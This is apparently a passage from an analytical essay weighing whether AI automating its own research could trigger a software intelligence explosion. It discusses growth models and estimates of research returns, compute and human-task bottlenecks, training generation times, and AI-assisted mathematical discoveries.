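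For most of human history, more people produced more ideas, and the resulting technology fed more people, so population growth accelerated. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. The acceleration ended in the twentieth century, when people in richer societies chose to have fewer children. This suggests that a feedback loop can produce accelerating growth for a long time, and that the acceleration can stop when one step no longer leads to the next.

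### The growth model

Some of Chollet's obstacles appear as parameters in the model that most recent work on the loop uses. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, devised it in 1995 to explain technological progress. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the compute needed for the same result, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

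where δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the company's compute stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L gives

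growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as A rises. This is the condition that r = λ/β is greater than 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in the same cases but otherwise has different values.)

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases, all with λ equal to 1 and a first doubling assumed to take 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues' estimate of the recent rate.

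| r | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until software is about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 times as long | 15 months |
| 1 | 1 | the same | 45 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | twice as long | 384 years |

When r is 0.5, A grows by the same amount every month, as in Bostrom's case where recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. When r is 2, the doubling times add up to no more than 15.4 months, however many doublings there are, so A reaches infinity in the equation, which must stop describing reality before then. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 because software will run into physical and computational limits.

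Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this framework in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). They concluded that software improvements alone could plausibly make progress accelerate, even if hardware did not improve, depending on the value of r.

### Estimating r

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort over a period when people did the work. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) does this in two ways, the first of which uses the number of papers published in a subfield as a stand-in for effort. This gave central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. The 90% intervals, which Chan and colleagues quote, are wide. One runs from 0.73 to 2.09 and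 another from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1.

Ho and Whitfill's second method measured effort by OpenAI's compute and staff since late 2022. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of spending, so effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew threefold a year, which makes r about 0.96. That implies almost steady growth, rather than the acceleration implied by the first method.

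Both measures of effort leave out a lot of relevant research. A count of language papers excludes work in computer vision, which provided much of the inspiration for the residual connections that let information skip layers in a language model. The measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute excludes the academic research the company builds on. Ho and Whitfill think that academic inputs have grown more slowly than those of companies, so including academic inputs would probably raise r. They also had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate, because they had only an average rate.

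Other errors could push r down. Chan and colleagues point out that software improved while compute was also growing fast, and that some improvements are only worthwhile with a lot of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. With compute fixed, researchers might find fewer such improvements, and if labour is a poor substitute for compute in experiments, r could fall well below 1. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r. Existing estimates also use the efficiency of training a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the efficiency of running one.

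Even if we knew r exactly, we would not know how quickly progress would accelerate, because that also depends on λ. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, even though λ is supposed to account for duplicated work. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. With that λ and the same r, Chan and colleagues' calculation has each doubling take about 89% as long as the last, and progress needs about three years to become ten times as fast.

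Economists developed and tested the model on industries that grow by a few percent a year, so it may not apply to a workforce that grows a thousandfold. Taken literally, the model implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that those researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. They think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and propose new experiments instead, such as giving teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much progress each team makes.

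Some direct evidence also indicates that AI and human labour have different returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as fast as possible. People gain about 1% in speed for every $2,500 of labour. The agent found its first improvements more cheaply than people do, but its gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run, and newer models may get further. Still, if AI researchers exhaust their ideas sooner than people do, values of r taken from human research are too high for them.

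### Forecasts based on the model

Davidson and Houlden used the growth model to make a forecast. They imagined that a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while its compute stays fixed. They ran the model many times with different values for the initial speed-up, the returns to research, the duplication of work and the distance to the ceiling. In about 60% of runs, more than three years of AI progress at recent rates happened in less than one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years of progress happened in that time.

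Their median value for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It rests on a chain of adjustments, several of them educated guesses:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Historical estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new, larger scale of hardware to find algorithms for | 1.7 |
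| Returns get worse as software approaches its ceiling | 1.2 |

The first adjustment doubles the estimate. Without it, the chain would end at 0.6, and progress would slow after its initial jump. The authors say that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers", which makes sense because a moderate change to one step in the table can move the result across the threshold, even though every step is reasonable.

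The 60% forecast also depends less on r than it seems to. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so fitting three years of AI progress into one with fixed compute requires six years of software progress. Their median estimate is that full automation would immediately make software progress eight times as fast, so the first year would bring eight years of software progress even if r were exactly 1 and the pace never rose further. At their median values, each doubling initially takes about 97% as long as the one before, and the acceleration ends about a sixth of the way to the ceiling. In a typical case, then, most of the gain comes from the sudden arrival of a huge workforce. Returns to research matter more for the ten-year outcome, which Davidson and Houlden consider unlikely.

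The initial speed-up is uncertain. Five researchers whom Davidson and Houlden cite estimated between twofold and twentyfold for AI progress as a whole, and a simple economic model gave fifteenfold for software. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI systems may already have found many of the easy improvements by the time full automation arrives.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more human researchers or training compute. They multiply the strengths of three links: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms raise a model's capabilities, and how much a more capable model adds to research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. They put the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They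 estimate the second from how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with training compute. With these values, the product is above 1 only if each extra point on the index increases research effort by more than about 15%.

To see how close this is, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in a survey. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. The survey figure is probably too high, so the true gain per point would be even lower.

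However, the threshold depends on the same uncertain returns as before. If the first link were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8% and the loop would already be over it. An average over 16 points also hides any recent rise. Anthropic's staff now informally report a twelvefold gain. If the reported gain rose from fourfold to twelvefold over fewer than about eight index points, each point would have raised reported productivity by more than 15% on average. Given the problems with self-reports, though, this would not show that the loop had crossed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the loop appears to be getting stronger and that they can't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

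METR's finding that Anthropic's pace doubled does not settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares the loop to an epidemic, which grows if each infected person infects more than one other. The equivalent number for AI is the extra research productivity that an improvement brings, divided by the extra difficulty it creates. Small gains grow from one generation of AI to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on compute or staff speeds up progress without changing the number. A company could therefore improve its models very quickly while the loop is too weak to sustain itself, or cross the threshold long before anyone notices progress accelerating. Burtsev also shows that improvements passing between companies could push the whole industry above 1 even if no single company is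 above 1.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, nonetheless changed its forecasts sharply because of METR's report. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had changed their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). But in November, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

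They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains reported by staff gave mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their own simulation in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, the speed-up they infer from METR's figures. Those runs had a median date of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

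These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The figure of 1.7 depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, and outsiders cannot check that guess. A speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance even in the version of the simulation with the shortest timelines. Keeping only the runs with such a speed-up means relying on combinations of assumptions that the group had recently considered very unlikely. The group recognises that something in its model was wrong but hasn't established what. Most of the simpler methods also extend trends without modelling the effect of AI on later research, so they are mainly evidence for premise 1, that AI will soon be able to do the research. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, what happens next will still depend on the returns to its work.

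### More researchers or better ones

The simplest growth model describes what Ord calls a labour explosion, in which researchers become more numerous but no better, whereas Good expected machines to become more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. Chan and colleagues suspect that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

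Modellers can include intelligence by converting it into numbers of researchers. Davidson and Houlden ask how many extra copies of an AI system would be as useful as a smarter version of it. Small machine learning experiments suggest that doubling the efficiency of training is as useful as about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. They settle on 2, which is the first and largest in their series of adjustments. Using this conversion rate in effect brings back the proportionality thesis, and there is little evidence about whether the rate stays the same beyond the human range.

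The correction could raise or lower r. If intelligence matters much more in research than the number of researchers, the true r is higher than the estimates. But if intelligence is also what we want the research to produce, r would be lower, because Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency. To illustrate what six years of progress might bring, Davidson and Houlden use a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of about a thousand times as many AI systems doing research, each thinking four times as fast. The gap in ability between each system and the best human expert would also be about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one. The growth model doesn't directly predict this last number, which matters most for whether machines would surpass human scientists.

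## Computing power, unautomated tasks and waiting time

The growth model treats labour as the only input to research. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, people to do the work AI can't, and time for training runs to finish. Premise 3 is that none of these holds the loop back. If it is false, progress could stall even if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

### Compute for experiments

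Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers is based on the compute needed to run them. The AI researchers would also need compute for experiments, which would come from the same stock of chips. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million without buying chips, each would have a ten-thousandth as much compute for experiments as before, even if running the researchers used no compute.

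How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experimenting. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it doesn't. Labour can substitute for compute if researchers who are short of compute can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. But if every promising idea eventually needs a large test, adding researchers only leaves more ideas waiting to be tested.

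A standard production function covers both cases. Suppose that compute and labour matter equally and that both start at 1. Then

research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows what happens to research effort when labour grows but compute does not.

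| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 (borderline) | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 |

With σ below 1, research effort has a ceiling that adding researchers cannot raise. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier, and in that case human researchers would have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible. With σ above 1, the condition is the usual one, that r exceeds 1. With σ equal to 1, r has to exceed 2 if compute and labour have equal weight and only labour grows.

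Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee as compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute should lead to 2% more compute per employee. Over the period, wages rose sharply relative to the price of compute, and compute per employee rose by an even larger proportion. Their 27 yearly observations gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

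They then tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. Yet a growing share of spending went on experiments, as one would expect if people could not replace them. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make the two inputs perfect complements.

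So the same data support an explosion or rule it out, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. There are reasons to doubt both versions. If the first were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but doing so changed it completely. The second relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments, so the estimate depends entirely on how headcount changed. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

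The first version is also less secure than the figure of 2.58 suggests. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but it is below the threshold. However, the threshold matters less than the theory implies. With a σ of 0.89 and equal weights, 10,000 times the labour still produces about 30 times the research effort, and the ceiling is more than 300 times the starting level. A company could therefore make a great deal of progress before noticing that an explosion was impossible.

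Companies might also find ways to learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-scale one, a company can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind raises the ceiling once without removing it, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolating from small tests would keep raising it. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, though small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

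Past AI progress supports Chan and colleagues' concern about improvements that pay off only in large training runs. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites work by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to frontier scale. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain when they excluded changes whose benefit depends on scale.

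Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that scale-dependent improvements count against an explosion but expects the effect to be small. He thinks companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs grow only a little in that time, so growing scale adds little to the measured progress, and most of that progress would still occur if compute stopped growing. This argument depends on a guess about how companies measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

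In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Yet he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Besides training finished models, a company uses compute to search for better algorithms through experiments, and most of those experiments never become a product. Some of the progress credited to algorithms may therefore have depended on compute, so its dominance may support the optimists about software less than it first seems to.

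Kaplan's figures weaken the case that the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two versions describes the present. If training runs stay below 10^26 operations while a company's stock of chips multiplies, the company can run more frontier-scale experiments every year. But it can do so only because it keeps adding chips, and a software-driven explosion is supposed to happen without more chips.

According to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. That is little evidence about what would happen with fixed compute, because a company whose spending on compute quadruples every year is unlikely to run into such a bottleneck.

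Extra compute may account for much of Anthropic's acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the pace of software progress then takes about 3.5 times the labour if compute is fixed, but only twice the labour if compute doubles as well. Tadepalli reasons that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute, so Anthropic probably did. Once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls from the 80% that METR guessed to less than half.

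Greenblatt's equation is the borderline case, where σ is 1. With its weights, a software-driven explosion needs an r above about 1.8. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, so if those estimates measure the returns to labour and compute together, only the highest would be enough.

Sceptics have long suspected that companies would not give automated researchers much compute. In 2025, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argued that leading companies had too few chips to give these researchers billions of dollars' worth, and that most research compute went to fairly predictable gains for the next model. It also predicted no obvious acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with what METR found a year later. But it proposed a useful test. If AI were speeding up its own research, companies would move compute from serving customers to research, so a falling research share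 would be evidence against the feedback loop. Outsiders may soon be able to check this, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute. If other companies publish theirs, economists will no longer have to assume that the research share is a third.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Even with unlimited compute, AI researchers would sometimes have to wait for people. A formula named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl shows how much this costs. If a share p of the original working time becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

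speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 90% of the work on a project ten times as fast as people did, and people still do the rest, the speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3. With AI that is a hundred times as fast it is 9.2, and with infinitely fast AI it is 10. When the AI is a hundred times as fast, the tenth of the work that people still do takes 92% of the project's time. Automating half of that tenth would raise the speed-up to 16.8, more than faster AI alone could achieve.

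The formula can also test claims about productivity. If Anthropic's staff get twelve times as much done, as they informally report, then AI must be speeding up at least 92% of what they used to do. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Automating 26% of the work would by itself allow at most a 1.35-fold speed-up. For the twelvefold and 26% figures both to be right, AI would also have to greatly speed up most of the work in which people are still closely involved.

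The economist William Baumol described a broader version of the same effect. Four players take as long to perform a string quartet as they did two centuries ago, while factories produce far more per worker. So concerts have become expensive compared with manufactured goods, and activities that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. In AI research, as code becomes almost free, nearly all of a project's cost comes from the judgement people still have to supply. Overall progress then depends on the slowest essential task. Tadepalli notes that Philippe Aghion and his co-authors, who modelled the effect of AI on economic growth, emphasised full automation for this reason.

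How tightly the slowest task binds depends, again, on substitution. Amdahl's formula assumes that a shortage of one kind of work can't be made good by doing more of another. In practice, a team with poor judgement about which experiment to run can sometimes run them all. Tadepalli's paper applies the production function from the previous section to research tasks instead of to compute and labour, with a fixed number of people who concentrate on the tasks AI can't do. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research output can rise to at most

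1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the people could produce alone. When σ is 0, this is Amdahl's limit for infinitely fast AI. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest possible output, σ = 0 | Highest possible output, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

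The two columns describe very different futures, and there is little evidence about which is closer to the truth. The value of 0.61 comes from a model of automation across the whole economy. Similar models take their values from studies of how machines replace workers in general, which may have little to do with how coding replaces scientific judgement.

Tadepalli's paper mainly aims to separate two kinds of progress that the simple growth model combines. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Like Chan and colleagues, he doubts that any number of mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one.

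In his model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks limit progress, while if only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to cover more tasks. In the second case, for example, a company with 1,000 people and enough compute for the equivalent of another 9,000 can never do more than 10,000 researchers' worth of work, however many tasks AI learns.

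Tadepalli estimated efficiency growth mainly from the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, and combined this with estimates based on training. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year while the number of researchers grew about 2.4-fold, so the returns are 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. For capability, he used METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. Given how task lengths vary in METR's test suite, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. After he removed the part of the trend due to growing training compute, the returns to capability were 3.45.

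Both figures are very uncertain, so Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that reflect the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Both were above the threshold in 49%. In another 37%, capability progressed fast enough for an explosion but efficiency didn't, and in 7% the reverse happened. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He concludes that a better measurement of how fast efficiency is improving would do more to resolve the question than better measurements of all his other inputs combined.

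If Tadepalli is right, unautomated tasks are not the main obstacle, and the argument's defenders should worry more about returns to research. But tasks can be hard for reasons other than length. If the tasks that resist automation are short but need judgement, such as deciding which of two experiments to run, a longer time horizon does not mean AI can do them, and his estimate of capability is too high.

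His model also leaves out compute for experiments, as he acknowledges. It models whether AI labour can replace human labour, and assumes that computing power is not an obstacle.

The limit set by unautomated tasks can also rise before research reaches it. If the share of work done by people falls from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the highest possible speed-up rises from 10 to 20 to 40 times, even under Amdahl's strict formula. The limit can keep rising this way even if AI never takes over the last task. The outcome depends on whether the human share shrinks fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

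Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek studied this possibility in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their model, improvements in software and hardware feed into each other and into the wider economy. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Korinek, report the paper's finding that sufficiently fast automation of research in both fields could in principle trigger an explosion even if some tasks remain unautomated. This gives premise 3 only limited support, because the result covers hardware as well as software and so does not show that software alone could trigger an explosion. Chan and colleagues also concede that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

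Cunningham and colleagues describe how the human share might stop shrinking. AI could become extremely good at research that consists of optimising a score, such as making a training script run faster, without getting better at other kinds of algorithmic improvement. The loop would then run quickly until it had used up the gains from optimising scores.

### How long each turn takes

A model has to finish training before it can help build its successor, and this wait is not caused by a shortage of workers or chips. Ord calls the time for one full cycle of self-improvement the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics, and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it. Their equations treat improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one.

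An example Chalmers quotes from Yudkowsky shows the effect of generation time most clearly. AI researchers take two years to double computing speed, which makes them twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. Each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into four years. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published an earlier version of the example in 1985. It assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each took twice as much work as the last, the researchers' extra speed would only offset the extra work, and every doubling would take two years.

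Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because designing and building a new computer always takes at least that long.

| Time since the start | Speed in Solomonoff's example | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 years | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3.75 years | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 times |
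| 5 years | – | 512 times |

The two cases look the same for almost four years. The second then settles into exponential growth, with speed rising 16-fold every year. This growth rate is far higher than before, but it no longer increases.

Ord proves that growth reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains from all those generations must add up without limit. Generation times can shrink towards zero without meeting the first condition. If the generations take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total time has no limit, so only finitely many happen before any given date. Ten generations take 2.9 years, a hundred take 5.2 and a thousand take 7.5.

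Meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. If generation times are a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, growth stays finite at every date, even if each turn multiplies ability by a larger factor than the last. If the times halve with each turn, growth reaches infinity even if each turn adds only the same small amount. Ord concludes that the speed of the loop, rather than the size of each gain, could produce a true singularity, but he thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

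This rules out growth to infinity, which hardly anyone expected, but an explosion is still possible. In the table, growth stops accelerating because every turn brings the same doubling. If the gains grew, with one turn doubling ability and the next quadrupling it, growth would keep accelerating even with every turn taking three months. Ord finds it plausible that growth would pass through four phases: exponential at human speed, accelerating as the turns get shorter, exponential at machine speed, and then levelling off as AI approaches some limit.

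Burtsev reaches a compatible conclusion with his epidemic model, in which small gains keep growing if the loop's reproduction number is above 1. Adding researchers or compute makes small gains compound faster, but a gain can multiply by no more than the reproduction number in each development cycle. If that number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a gain grows at most 2.25-fold in a year. To exceed that rate, a company has to shorten the cycle.

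In Ord's examples, a cycle takes decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, months for a better way to train models, and seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. An agent could rewrite that software thousands of times a day. But Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same, because the fast cycles improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. The most important cycle for now is the one that includes training, and Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more.

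They also suggest two ways around this. A company can keep improving the same model after its main training run, for instance with further training on particular tasks, and start using each improved version immediately. It can also use more efficient training methods to reach a given level of ability sooner. With four times the efficiency, a three-month run would take about three weeks, but the model would be no more capable than before. To get a much better model, the company would have to use some of the added efficiency to improve ability instead of saving time. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go, and that there is no direct evidence about how much waiting slows progress.

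Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the later training in which models learn from checkable answers. The figures would help outsiders see whether the loop was getting faster. But he argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns and generation times may change later.

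Ord also warns against taking much comfort from these limits. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, every year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate. He thinks this would carry many of the same dangers, even without infinite growth or further acceleration. Society would have a tenth of the time to notice what each new generation of systems could do.

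## Discovery by proposing answers and checking them

Even if premises 1 to 3 are true, they imply only that AI will be very good at AI research. Premise 4 is that this ability carries over to other sciences. AI has made most of its best-known discoveries in mathematics and computer science, where it can often produce many candidate answers and test each one. Whether premise 4 holds depends on how much of this success came from having a good test.

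### How the method works

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows the method in a simple form. A person supplies a rough program that gives some answer to a problem, and a verifier that scores any answer. Suppose the problem is to place 26 circles inside a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The verifier makes sure that no circles overlap or stick out, then adds up the radii. The first program might just put equal circles in rows. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

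1. It gives a language model some of the best programs so far, with their scores, and asks for a better one.
2. It runs the new program to get an arrangement of circles.
3. The verifier scores the arrangement and rejects it if it breaks the rules.
4. High-scoring programs go into a store, along with some weaker but unusual ones, and the next round draws on that store.

Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's best arrangement without knowing how the system found it. Symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits data, often uses a similar loop of proposing answers and checking them.

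By late May 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and other mathematicians had tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It slightly improved on the best known answer on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have found any one of these results in a few months. But the problems came from several areas of mathematics, and few people are experts in all of them.

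A good verifier lets an unreliable model produce reliable answers. Suppose a model solves a problem once in every thousand attempts. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is over 99%, and a perfect verifier will pick it out. But if the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, it will accept about ten wrong answers for every correct one, however many attempts the model makes. So extra compute can make up for a weak model only if the verifier is almost perfect.

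Developers use the same kind of check to train models. In training on verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a verifier marks each one right or wrong, and the training procedure makes reasoning like that in the successful attempts more likely. Unlike AlphaEvolve's loop, which improves only the answer to one problem, this training changes the model itself, which may then do better on problems it has never seen. A model that only imitates human text learns to write what people would write, but with a verifier it can also learn from a method that no person has used, as long as it sometimes hits on that method by itself. As late as April 2025, commentators were asking why models that had memorised so much had discovered nothing. Cunningham and Rush (2026), in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, suggest that the shift to this kind of training may explain what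 changed.

### Results in mathematics and computer science

The method works best on problems that can be solved by finding an example, because an example is usually much easier to check than to find. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map in complex numbers can be undone near every point, then another polynomial map undoes it everywhere. A single counterexample is enough to refute it, and several independent mathematicians soon confirmed that Claude had found one.

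Proofs are harder to check than examples because one wrong step can invalidate a long argument. Lean, a proof assistant that dates from 2013, spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking by hand, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). The user writes the proof in Lean's programming language, and the software accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules. In May 2026, George Tsoukalas and colleagues described an agent in which a language model proposes proofs and Lean checks each step. The agent solved nine open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

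Six months later, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) lie on a single line, apart from some that mathematicians already understand. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In August, Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had shown that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. AI then proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts worked through the proof, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

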